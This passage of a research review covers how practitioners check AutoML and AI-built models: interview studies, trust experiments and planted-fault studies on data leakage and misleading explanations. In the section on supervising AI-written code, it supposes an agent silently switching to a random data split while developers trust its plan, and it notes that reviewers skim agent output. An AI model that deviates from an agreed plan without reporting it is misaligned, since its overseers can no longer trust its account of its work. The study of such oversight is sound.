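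The two people who tracked the search did so differently. One looked at learning curves, which plot a model's performance as training proceeds. If the training curve keeps improving while the validation curve gets worse, the model is memorising the training data. But duplicate rows and leaky columns improve both curves, so these problems don't show up. He also watched the curve for the test data, and if his team changed any settings in response, the test set was no longer an independent check.

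The other interviewee sampled some of the candidate models and compared their accuracy and speed. He also said he could deploy a new model automatically once its results passed a threshold. Data leakage can inflate those results, which makes the model more likely to pass the threshold and be deployed.

Sun and colleagues observed that people with less experience relied more on what the platform offered and were less likely to devise their own checks. When participants talked about leaked data, they meant a loss of privacy, and seven of them limited the sensitive information that reached the tool. One participant's company masked gender before handing over the data. This protects customers but prevents the person building the model from comparing its error rates for men and women.

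### Building a second model

*Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that some users went much further and also built a model by hand. The study is based on interviews with 16 people between October 2019 and March 2020. They had an average of five years of experience with machine learning. Six worked on models that affected real products or decisions, eight on prototypes, and two on academic research.

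Five of the 16 interviewees built models by hand to compare with the software's. One, a supply chain programme manager, wanted to check that the predictions went in the expected direction and that nothing looked abnormal. Six interviewees, including two of those five, went back to building models entirely by hand for critical projects, where they would have to justify the model's design and predictions.

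A researcher who built a logo detector gave his tool the top mark for visibility because he could log every run and look at every network the search produced. But he had "no idea" what those networks were doing, and one good run did not reassure him. He said you cannot "put your signature on the models" without hands-on experience.

This attitude is reasonable for someone accountable for the result, and working through the data by hand gives them more chances to notice an odd column. But the interviews contain no evidence that the hand-built models had fewer faults. If a table leaks information about the target, a second model trained on it will have the same problem as the first. Scientists who knew their subjects well also missed the leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan found in 17 research fields.

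Only one participant, a data scientist at a travel company, spoke clearly about the kind of leakage that matters here. He said that AutoML detects a leak only when a column has "like a 99.99% correlation" with the target, so he structured the data himself. Software with such a high threshold would miss even a blatant leak like the lender's collection calls, which alone give an AUC of 0.95 but have a correlation with default of only about 0.75.

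A data scientist at a small healthcare company described the clearest case of a user catching a misleading score. He used a tool to identify objects in videos, and it reported 94% accuracy and 94% precision. When his team exported the model and tried it, they "didn't see anywhere close to that". The evaluation may have been flawed, or the exported model may not have worked as it did inside the tool, but nothing on the results screen indicated a problem. The team eventually gave up AutoML.

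A product manager at a large retailer put a fraud detection model into service "without really reading up all the details". After deployment, he had to go back to the documentation when he needed to explain the model's decisions to business colleagues.

### Oversight inside companies

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 analysts and managers at organisations of many sizes for *Fits and Starts*. Only eight participants or their teams actively used AutoML. Ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but neither used it nor planned to, so the sample is less informative about practice than its size suggests. The researchers worked for Tableau, which sells data visualisation software, and recruited participants through contacts and earlier studies.

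People in these companies did most of their work before and after the automated model search. One interviewee's team spent 40–50% of its time combining data from different sources. At a large financial firm, models with a financial impact went through a strict approval process. Once a model was in use, somebody might monitor it for drift, a change in the data that makes its predictions less accurate over time.

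One participant thought that a person can spot a "clearly wrong" forecast more easily than the software can. Others doubted that an analyst who noticed a problem would know what to do next. How easily people notice a fault after deployment depends on its size and on how soon the actual outcomes are known. With the lender's leaky model, staff might notice a jump in approvals within days. If a model were only slightly worse than its test score, they would not see that it was clearly wrong until borrowers defaulted.

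Many participants worried about people using AutoML without training in statistics or computer science. One compared building models without understanding them to "giving a loaded gun to a child" and wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Another predicted that "people will make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them". Both were among the eleven who did not use AutoML. Nearly all the participants were experts, so the study mostly records what experts think of non-experts. It mentions the possibility that someone could put an unvetted model into production, but describes no case in which this caused harm.

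The worry is still plausible, since finding a leaky column takes knowledge that the software doesn't supply. But a manager in telecommunications, who did use AutoML, pointed out that a company's best-trained specialists are usually busy with bigger problems. For a small question, the choice may be between an analyst's imperfect prediction and no prediction. That argument is fair when a mistake would do little harm, but it is a poor one for a model that decides who gets a loan.

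### What the checks look at

The table below sorts the checks from the three studies by what people examined. Each number is how many participants the researchers linked to a practice, and "some" means the study gives no count. The table omits routine data cleaning by Xin and colleagues' participants.

| Object of the check | Sun and colleagues (19 people) | Xin and colleagues (16 people) | Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (29 people) |
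|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2, with other metrics or by hand | Some, against the performance they expected | 1, for drift after deployment |
| Plausibility against other results | 1, against an earlier model | 5, against a hand-built model | 2, against common sense |
| Process | 2, through learning curves or sampled candidates | 6, through the search history | None |
| Data | None | 2, for leaks or anomalies | Some, during preparation |
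| Split | None | 1, for data ordered in time | None |
| Subgroups | None | None | None |

Most of these checks concern the score and whether it is plausible, which reveal little about faults such as duplicate rows or a random split of time-ordered data. The split comes up in only one of the 64 interviews, when the data scientist at the travel company mentions constructing test sets for time-ordered data.

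No participant in the three studies described comparing a model's errors between groups of people, partly because of what the researchers asked about. Sun and colleagues left fairness to future research, and interviews about fairness work are a better source on that subject.

A check with a low count may still be common. The researchers held open conversations and did not take every participant through the same list, so a data scientist who always splits data by date may find this too obvious to mention. Sun and colleagues also organised their table around ways of coping with a tool's shortcomings, so it could easily omit a routine habit.

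The samples would be too small for estimates even if every participant had reported every check. Three out of 19 is 16%, but with a random sample of that size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 40%. The participants were also volunteers rather than a random sample, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts. People who are keen to discuss their work may be more careful than average.

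Interviewees may also overstate how much they check. People describe the checks they remember, and perhaps the ones that sound responsible, which may be more than they do when they are busy. The interviewers did not inspect the pipelines, so nobody knows how many faults the checks caught or missed. The engineer in finance said her company did "a lot of such testing", which may well be true, but this doesn't show whether the testing ever stopped a bad model.

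### Supervising code that AI writes

All three studies predate capable model-building agents, and the closest newer evidence concerns related kinds of work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a single task, collected in July and August 2025. Nearly all the respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities. The majority used ChatGPT, and only seven named Claude Code, an agent, as their main tool.

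When asked how they had decided that the output was acceptable, 52.8% of respondents described running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, and 19.4% reading the code. Some did more than one of these. Only 7.5% compared the output with a known result, 2.8% used a set of automated tests, and 2.0% asked another person to check. Fifty-five of the accounts concerned statistics or machine learning. The researcher ran the code in 24 of these, and in seven of those 24, that was the only check.

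Running the code is a weak check, since a leaky pipeline runs without errors. Some respondents used stronger checks, and one tried the code on a small dataset with a known regression result. A similar test for a predictive pipeline is to shuffle the outcomes before running it. A sound pipeline should then score about as well as chance, while one that chooses its inputs before splitting the data into training and test sets will usually score higher.

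Respondents with more programming experience did not report more checks. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not clearly related to the checks they described, but it was higher among those who trusted the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and those who felt able to do the task alone (0.30). A reviewer's assurance that she has checked the code is therefore weak evidence unless she also says how she checked it. The study relies on self-reports, which can be inaccurate, and it counted only explicit statements, which probably makes some checks look rarer than they were. However, its results agree with those of *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), which, according to O'Brien and colleagues, also found mostly informal checking in interviews with 14 scientists.

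People who supervise agents can examine more than a results screen. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers used agents for general software, not specifically for machine learning. They often began oversight before the agent wrote any code, by restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and did most of their checking at the end.

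Planning lets users specify how an agent should build a model. A lender's analyst can tell the agent to split the data by date and to exclude every column that staff fill in after the loan is made, whereas an AutoML tool may apply its default split. But several developers later treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. If the agent had switched to a random split halfway through, an analyst who relied on the plan would still believe that the model was tested on the latest loans.

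Developers also relied on passing tests, since reading test results takes less time than reading code. Ordinary software tests check whether code does what its author intended, so a function that correctly loads the number of reminder letters would pass. The more important test would check whether the lender knew that number on the day of the application, but somebody has to think of writing it.

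Another shortcut was to skim the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. When the work involved an unfamiliar library or language, some developers trusted the agent. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their results agreed, but if both agents receive the same table with data leakage, they can produce the same inflated score.

One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others were content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary given the amount of material, but they did not measure how many errors got through.

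*Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports interviews from September and October 2025 in which data visualisation professionals described how they verify language model output. None of the studies discussed here focuses on practitioners who approve predictive models built by agents, so the findings are relevant only to the extent that the work is similar. The agents have also changed since 2025. The developers at Microsoft and elsewhere mostly delegated small tasks, partly so that they could review the results. The agent that Brilliantov and colleagues tested in 2026 worked on one model for up to 24 hours, which leaves a reviewer with far more code to read and a stronger reason to skim it.

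## Experiments on trust: what makes people willing to deploy a generated model

In interviews, people describe the checks they say they do, while in experiments, researchers can test whether changing what a reviewer sees changes the decision. Three groups of researchers have run such experiments with AutoML. They measured trust, confidence or willingness to deploy, but none planted a fault for participants to find.

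### One more chart, the same models

In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), Drozdal, Dass and colleagues first had four computer science graduate students spend half an hour with each of four commercial tools. All four students said they didn't understand what the software was doing. Their comments suggested that the tools mainly lacked charts of the data and an explanation of how the software constructs features. The researchers then tested the effect of adding one of these to a tool.

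Twenty students with machine learning experience took part, 15 of them graduate students. Instead of using a tool, each student read a packet of screenshots from IBM's AutoAI, with the company's name removed, showing four pipelines that the software had built to decide on loan applications. The standard packet included the raw data table, several metrics, a count of each type of error and a chart of the most important inputs.

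An extended packet showed the same models with extra material. Ten students got charts of how the values in each column were distributed, with written explanations. The other ten got a diagram of how the software had transformed columns into new features. Every student read the standard packet and one extended packet, in random order, and said after each whether they would deploy any of the four models.

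Of the 20 students, 17 would deploy none of the models when given the standard packet, but 16 would deploy one when a chart or diagram was added. At least 13 students therefore gave opposite answers about the same four models. Average trust in the tool rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and the students' rating of their own understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Willingness to deploy correlated more strongly with trust (0.67) than with understanding (0.38).

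This is a very large change given how little the additions could reveal. A distribution chart might expose a column full of zeros or a few impossible ages, but not duplicate rows or a random split of time-ordered data. The diagram showed the accuracy after each transformation and highlighted the path to the best result. A leaky column would only make that search look more successful. Nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would deploy a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the data charts, a difference that could easily be chance.

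The design has some weaknesses. Students who read both packets could see what the researchers had added and may have guessed that it was expected to increase trust. Randomizing the order doesn't prevent this. No packet had an irrelevant addition, such as a longer description of the software, so the students may have been persuaded by the content of the charts or just by having more to look at. Drozdal and colleagues also caution that professionals may need different information than students do.

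### Metrics first, the data split near the bottom

In the same session, the 20 students sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how important it was for trusting an AutoML tool. The table shows the top five and the bottom four by average position.

| Rank | Information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation metrics |
| 2 | Charts of model performance |
| 3 | How the software preprocessed the raw data |
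| 4 | The meaning of each column |
| 5 | The distribution of each column |
| 24 | How the software split the data into training and test sets |
| 25 | How it constructed features |
| 26 | The model's hyperparameters |
| 27 | How the software tuned the hyperparameters |

The students' low ranking of the data split matters because the score, which they ranked highest, depends on it. A random split can make the lender's model look better than it is, and without a split the score is nearly worthless.

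The students may have assumed that a commercial tool splits data properly, and an item ranked 24th can still matter to people. But the default split is one of the choices a person is supposed to check. The meaning of each column ranked fourth, which is more encouraging because that information could lead someone to the reminder letters.

The card about knowing how the software constructed features ranked 25th, and a similar one about seeing how existing features became new ones ranked 16th. Yet the diagram of that process accompanied nine out of ten decisions to deploy. People may be poor judges of what persuades them to trust a model.

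In *XAutoML*, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with 24 cards and a more varied group of 36 people: data scientists, AutoML researchers and domain experts such as healthcare staff. Performance metrics again came first, with an average position of 4.5, ahead of charts of those metrics at 8.6. No card mentioned how the software splits the data. Participants could write their own cards, but none of the seven who did asked about the split.

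The groups disagreed about background information on the columns. Domain experts ranked it 7.9 on average, second only to metrics, while data scientists ranked it 16.4. The data scientists said they always explore the data before using AutoML, so they don't need a tool to show it. That is a good reason if they also learn when each column gets its values, which they can't see from a chart of the data.

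Zöller and colleagues then built a tool that displays the search and explains the resulting models. After the same 36 people used it, their agreement with a statement of trust in AutoML's models rose from 2.77 to 4.00 out of 5. Everyone saw the ordinary output first and the new tool second, in an interview with one of the tool's developers, so practice and politeness may account for part of the rise. When asked about what was on the screen, 97% of participants correctly named the important inputs. They could evidently read the display, but this doesn't show whether they would have noticed a fault in it.

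### Better models, lower confidence

People can also trust a generated model too little. In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) gave 30 professional data scientists up to half an hour to build a model that predicts heart disease, using the records of 303 patients. Half of them, chosen at random, used a prototype AutoML tool that produced and ranked up to eight pipelines. The others wrote their own code in a notebook, with an outline and five suggested algorithms.

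| | With AutoML | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 15 |
| Participants who made an error | 0 | 7 |
| Average AUC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 (only the 8 without errors) |
| Average confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Two of the seven who made errors never split the data, and the researchers describe the resulting scores as very high but incorrect. These were working data scientists with written instructions, which makes it harder to assume that practitioners will always remember the split. Other participants reported a different metric from the one in the instructions, which does not necessarily mean anything was wrong with the model. The AutoML tool split the data and calculated the AUC automatically, so its users could not make either mistake.

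The difference in AUC is weaker evidence than the errors. Wang and colleagues took the scores from recordings of the sessions and do not describe a common test set. The AutoML users also chose from largely the same few pipelines, so a lucky train-test split could have raised all of their scores together. If a fifth of the 303 patients were in the test data, chance would typically move an AUC near 0.9 by about 0.04, which is twice the gap between the groups. The automated models were plausibly still better.

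The hand-builders were more confident, although nearly half of them had made an error. Wang and colleagues suggest that people believe in a model more when they have put work into it. The averages don't show how confident the seven who made errors were, but a manager who relied on the builders' confidence would have preferred the hand-built models, which had all the errors. In that comparison, the distrust of the generated models was misplaced. Still, 2.4 out of 5 is a defensible rating for a model built in half an hour from data on 303 patients, and almost all the hand-builders said they would have liked more time to study the data and talk to experts in the field.

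Confidence in a model also differed from trust in the tool. The AutoML users' trust in the technology rose from 2.7 to 3.5 during the session, and all 15 wanted to use it in their daily work, even though they doubted the model it had just given them. One of the students in Drozdal's study made the same distinction and would still trust a tool after refusing to deploy an inaccurate model from it. Surveys of trust in AutoML may therefore be weak evidence of which models people would approve.

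Automation did leave people time to look more closely. They spent an average of 9.7 minutes on the ranking and 3.9 on the details of individual pipelines, and seven of the 15 edited the generated code. Two improved the score, two submitted a slightly worse model, and three went back to the original. Some made a change mainly to see whether the score would move as they expected, and felt reassured when it did. A pipeline with data leakage would also pass this check, because its score responds to changes in the settings too.

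### Whether transparency earns trust or buys it

Researchers usually take results like Drozdal's to mean that transparency earns trust. *Position* (2024), which argues for AutoML designed around its users, calls transparency and interpretability "an important source of trust" and cites the experiment as support. Sun and colleagues list other tools whose visualisations raised trust. On this view, the 17 students were right to accept a model only when they could judge it.

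A less flattering explanation is that the added chart made the models look well documented, so the students trusted them more and became more willing to deploy them without doing any extra checks.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines warranted trust in a way that helps to separate these explanations. Trust is warranted if changing the model's trustworthiness would change how much people trust it. Drozdal and colleagues instead kept the models fixed and changed the display. The table below shows what share of reviewers would deploy a model under each explanation. The 15% and 80% for the sound model are Drozdal's results, assuming at least one of the four models was fit for use. The figures for the leaky model are invented.

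| | Sound model, standard screens | Sound model, added chart | Leaky model, standard screens | Leaky model, added chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency earns trust | 15% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Transparency buys trust | 15% | 80% | 15% | 80% |

The two rows differ only in the last column, and neither Drozdal nor Zöller collected data for it. Drozdal and colleagues also did not establish whether their four models were sound. If they were, the standard screens led 17 people to turn down a usable model. If they were not, the reported rise in trust was mistaken, because the added chart led 16 people to accept a bad model.

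There is some indirect evidence on each side. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) discusses two medical systems in which readable intermediate steps, such as definitions of medical concepts, helped users think through analytical choices and contribute what they knew. That is closer to scrutiny than a higher trust rating is, but it comes from the researchers' reflection on their own systems rather than a test with known faults. On the other side, a participant in *AutoDOViz* (2023), a study of software that automates decision optimisation rather than model building, couldn't see what happened behind the screen but said "it does seem to inspire trust".

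People can examine a model carefully and still make the wrong choice. Zöller and colleagues illustrate their tool with an imaginary physician who wants to predict cardiovascular disease. She rejects the best-scoring model because the patient's sex is its second most important input, and picks one that makes more sense to her. But sex is an established risk factor for heart disease, so the display may have helped her reject the better model for a bad reason. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls this under-reliance, and calls trusting a system more than it merits over-reliance.

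In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch asked 179 US college students, rather than practitioners, to use a model's advice to predict whether other students would pass. Some models used inputs designed by experts, such as the number of test scores above the class average. Others used inputs from automatic tools. Those from TSFRESH were especially obscure, such as a correlation calculated from mouse clicks. All the models were about equally accurate, and roughly a quarter of their recommendations were wrong.

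Participants made 12 decisions with each kind of input. With the experts' inputs, they accepted an average of 2.41 wrong recommendations and rejected 0.88 correct ones. With TSFRESH's inputs, they accepted 1.81 wrong ones and rejected 3.42 correct ones. Tang and Bosch describe these as counts over all 36 rounds, but together with the appropriate decisions they add up to 12. If three of the 12 recommendations for each kind of input were wrong, participants accepted about 90% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice with the experts' familiar inputs, and about 62% and 60% with TSFRESH's obscure ones.

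Familiar inputs thus made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice but only slightly better at telling them apart, so the added trust was mostly unearned. However, these students were judging single predictions, and even a sound model gets some of those wrong. A practitioner who approves a model has to judge the pipeline behind it. To measure how well practitioners do that, researchers have to plant an error in the data or the model.

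## Experiments with planted errors: what practitioners find and overlook

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) put faults into a dataset, trained models on it, and watched eleven data scientists examine the results with an explanation tool. The researchers chose the faults after asking six data scientists which problems came up in their daily work.

The dataset was a public extract from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained the models themselves, without AutoML. The eleven participants worked at a large technology company. Each received a notebook with the data and a model, and a printed tutorial on one of two tools. Six people read the curves of a generalised additive model and five read SHAP plots. After exploring on their own, they answered ten questions, six of them about the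 issues in the table.

| Issue | What the researchers did | What they asked about | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees into three categories with the same meaning | Type of employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | Each version and income | 3 of 11 |
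| Arbitrary bins | Cut weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Left the data as they were | Whether the model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Showed explanations of 20 wrong predictions | How to make the model more accurate | 8 of 11 |

The first four are faults in the data. Each of the eleven people could have noticed all four, and together they noticed 11 out of a possible 44, or a quarter. They did far better on the age of the data, but the wording of that question made the problem almost explicit.

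The filled-in ages work much like leakage, because the researchers changed them only for people with one outcome. Suppose somebody set the age of 160 of the lender's 1,600 defaulters to 38. If 500 borrowers really are 38 and 8% of them default, the default rate at that age would rise to about 30%. A model would learn that 38-year-olds are likely to default, and the pattern would hold in a test set with the same fault. It would not hold for new applicants, because their ages can't be changed based on an outcome nobody knows yet.

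This fault was visible as a spike in the model's predictions at 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with the SHAP plot, concluded "All's good!" and reported the highest possible confidence. This comparison could not have exposed the fault, because the plot accurately showed the faulty data. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

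The questions pointed at the affected columns, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. An analyst looking at a results screen gets no such pointer, so unprompted detection could well be lower. But most participants did not know this dataset, and an analyst who works with the same records every week might immediately notice that a spike at 38 is odd. The sample is also tiny. If four of eleven people notice a fault, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 69%. Nobody examined a clean version of the data, so it is unknown how often these participants would have suspected a sound column.

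### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then ran an online survey that showed the same data, models and tools to 197 people with some machine learning experience. Respondents saw the output of common commands but could not explore the data themselves.

For 97 of the 197, the researchers had rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. On the lender's chart, this might put the purpose of the loan at the top and the reminder letters at the bottom.

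People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so at least some of them had looked at the content. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and few people in either group said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. The remaining participants, about two thirds, favoured deploying a model trained on faulty data from 1994.

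In this survey, nonsensical charts did not measurably reduce support for the model. This suggests that people who become more willing to deploy a model after seeing a chart, as Drozdal's students did, may not be responding to what the chart reveals. Many participants explained their rating by citing the performance figures and their own past experience. One participant, who had seen rearranged labels, made up a story to fit them about a married, college-educated person with a full-time job, and found that it "makes actual sense".

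Most of them also misread the charts. When asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction meant, 5.6% described it accurately and 54.6% did not understand it at all, often mistaking it for the prediction itself. That mistake makes it very hard to tell a sensible chart from a scrambled one.

Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident, but the correlations with experience were weak: −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model, or about 3% and 7% of the variation. The researchers nevertheless call the relation strong. Some beginners did well. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years, looking at rearranged charts, saw no "red flags".

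The ratings are weaker evidence than the faults participants missed in the sessions. No survey respondent would have lost money on a bad model, and an online survey that pays $20 attracts some people who click through it. The researchers removed 56 of the 253 responses because the written answers were gibberish or copies of each other, but a few careless responses may remain.

### Working with and without a tool

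The first study compared two explanation tools with each other, but not with having no tool. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) compared having a tool with having none, in an experiment with 119 practitioners, whose most common job title was data scientist. They publicly registered their hypotheses and method of analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards.

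They used the census data again and kept two of the faults, the ages of 38 and the duplicated education column. The researchers had again trained the models themselves. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group worked in an ordinary notebook with no explanation tool and had to find or write the code for any chart they wanted. Two groups got ready-made charts, one from a generalised additive model and the other from SHAP. The last two got interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter cases, edit an applicant's details and see how the prediction changed.

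Everybody answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income and why the model had misclassified a certain person. Each question came with an optional hint.

| | No tool | Additive model charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Average minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
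| Reported mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Average score out of 100 | 59 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 42 |

People with any tool spent about a fifth as long on the questions as people without one, and answered fewer of them correctly. Kaur and colleagues report a 17% loss of accuracy, by which they mean 17 percentage points. Relative to the score of the group without a tool, the drop is 28%.

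The effects are large by the usual standards of such experiments. Group membership accounted for 13% of the variation between people in time and 12% in accuracy. The 17-point gap is about 0.9 times the typical spread of scores within a group, so many people with tools still did better than people without them.

The shorter times alone prove little, because a tool is supposed to save time. The group without one also had to read documentation and write code, and its times varied enormously. The evidence against the tools is that people using them spent less time and also gave worse answers.

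These results do not show that charts do harm. For at least one question, the group without a tool could see the same type of chart by opening the hint, and its members opened three hints on average. They differed from the others mainly because they had to ask for a chart or make one. The hints alone do not explain their better answers either, since people with the interactive tools opened just as many and still scored about 41.

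The five questions tested whether participants understood the data and the model, not whether they could find a fault. Participants also rated, from 0 to 7, how likely it was that the data had errors in its missing values or contained redundant features. Those who scored higher on the five questions tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.30. More importantly, the researchers named both faults when they asked for the ratings, so participants who hadn't noticed either fault before could still give a high rating.

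Practitioners who scored higher tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25). Part of this may reflect differences between the groups, because those who worked without a tool were both more accurate and less confident.

### Good-enough answers and other explanations

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited time and attention, so they rarely compare all the options and usually settle for the first one that seems good enough. Simon called this satisficing. On this account, practitioners who are given a ready-made chart see a plausible answer at once and stop looking, whereas those who have to write code work on the problem long enough to notice more.

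The answer options allow a test of this account. Each question had five options, of which two counted as correct, one fully accurate and one plausible. Of the three wrong options, one was implausible and two were plausible. One of the plausible wrong options looked obvious on the charts, and the other fitted a common belief about income. Somebody choosing at random would score 40 on average, and the four groups with tools scored between 41 and 44.

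| Type of answer | Blind choice | With a tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Plausible, right or wrong | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| Implausible and wrong | 20% | 15% | 6% |

The groups with tools did not choose plausible answers more often than chance, which is evidence that the charts did not draw people towards those answers. The only sign of such an effect is that, among the plausible wrong answers, people mainly chose the one that looked obvious on the charts. Much of the pattern would also fit participants who clicked through five questions in four minutes to collect a $25 gift card. The researchers recruited on social media and messaging platforms and removed only seven responses as spam.

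Random assignment should have spread careless people evenly between the groups, so carelessness cannot by itself explain the difference between them. It could if careless people quit when given an empty notebook but stayed when given charts to click past. The paper reports the final size of each group but not how many people dropped out of each. The final groups were similar in size, which is weak evidence against uneven dropout.

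The results for the interactive tools did not match the researchers' prediction that such tools would hold people's attention and improve their answers. People spent as little time with them as with the plain charts, reported more effort, and did no better. The researchers then suggested that these people had settled for a poor answer out of frustration. That is plausible, and one participant did call the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". But the researchers' theory now attributes bad answers to too little effort in two groups and too much in two others, which makes it hard to refute.

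Information overload explains the interactive groups' results more directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether their inner workings were visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants judged single predictions and did not review a pipeline, but the result suggests that showing reviewers more information may not help them catch more mistakes.

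Another possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it, even when checking would be easy. Some remarks from the 2020 study fit this explanation well. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who did not fully understand what SHAP values were, assumed that the tool showed them for a reason. But people also defer to popular textbooks and senior colleagues. To separate automation bias from ordinary deference, researchers would have to show people the same chart and tell some that software made it and others that a colleague did, which none of these experiments did.

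The simplest explanation is that many practitioners do not know how to read the charts. The 2020 survey supports this, but in the 2024 experiment more experienced people were no less likely to settle for a quick answer, although they avoided the visually obvious wrong answers somewhat more often.

These explanations call for different remedies. Training helps people who misread charts, and a simpler display helps people who are overloaded. People who stop looking too early may do better if they have to write down what they expect before they see the chart, or make the chart themselves. But people also make errors when they work by hand, as the hand-builders in Wang and colleagues' experiment did.

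### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In the 2020 study, participants did best when the question named the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested how much a warning helps in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a feature of the training data that correlates with the outcome but has no meaningful connection to it. Their example is a model that appears to recognise arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

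They built such models by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and measured the share that the model then moved to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class. This check matters because a fault planted in the data does not always affect the model.

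Two hundred people then assessed a model that identifies dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, so not all were practitioners. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the others no warning. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment and gave their reasons.

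Without a warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that the model relied on a spurious signal. With a warning, only one kind helped, and only for signals that people could see. This kind of explanation measures how strongly the model responds to a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag", so it can only test concepts that the user has already thought of.

Part of the reason is the explanations themselves. Most images have no tag, and on those images Adebayo and colleagues could not reliably distinguish a faulty model's explanations from a sound one's. A reviewer who looks only at ordinary cases may therefore see no sign of the fault. The maps that highlight influential parts of an image also sometimes marked the tag as important to a model that ignored it, so a reviewer who trusted them would reject some sound models.

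Errors are a little easier for a reviewer to spot in a table of loans. Every borrower has a number in the column for reminder letters, even if it is zero, so the column would appear at the top of a summary plot even if nobody asked about it. Duplicate rows and a random split of time-ordered data are more like the blurred background, which the explanations hardly showed even to people who knew about it.

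*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes scoring types of explanation by how well they reveal a signal that the user does not know about. The score measures whether an explanation contains the information needed for detection, but not whether a busy analyst would notice it. Only the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues tested this with people.

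### Checking an analysis that AI wrote

Researchers supplied all the models discussed so far. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study in which 22 professionals at a large software company were given analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an AI assistant. The assistant answered questions about tables of orders, flights or films by writing and running Python code. The tasks involved filtering, grouping and counting, but no predictive models.

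The researchers used the assistant's own errors instead of planting them. They ran real analysts' questions through the assistant and picked ones it had got wrong, along with two it had answered correctly. Each participant first did a practice task with an error included to make them vigilant, then checked between one and four analyses. They could read the assistant's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original table, the intermediate results and the final answer, but they could not ask the assistant anything further.

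In 41 of the 52 sessions, participants began by checking the procedure, asking what the assistant had done. In 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a possible problem but not yet settled it, they turned next to the data, asking whether the numbers made sense.

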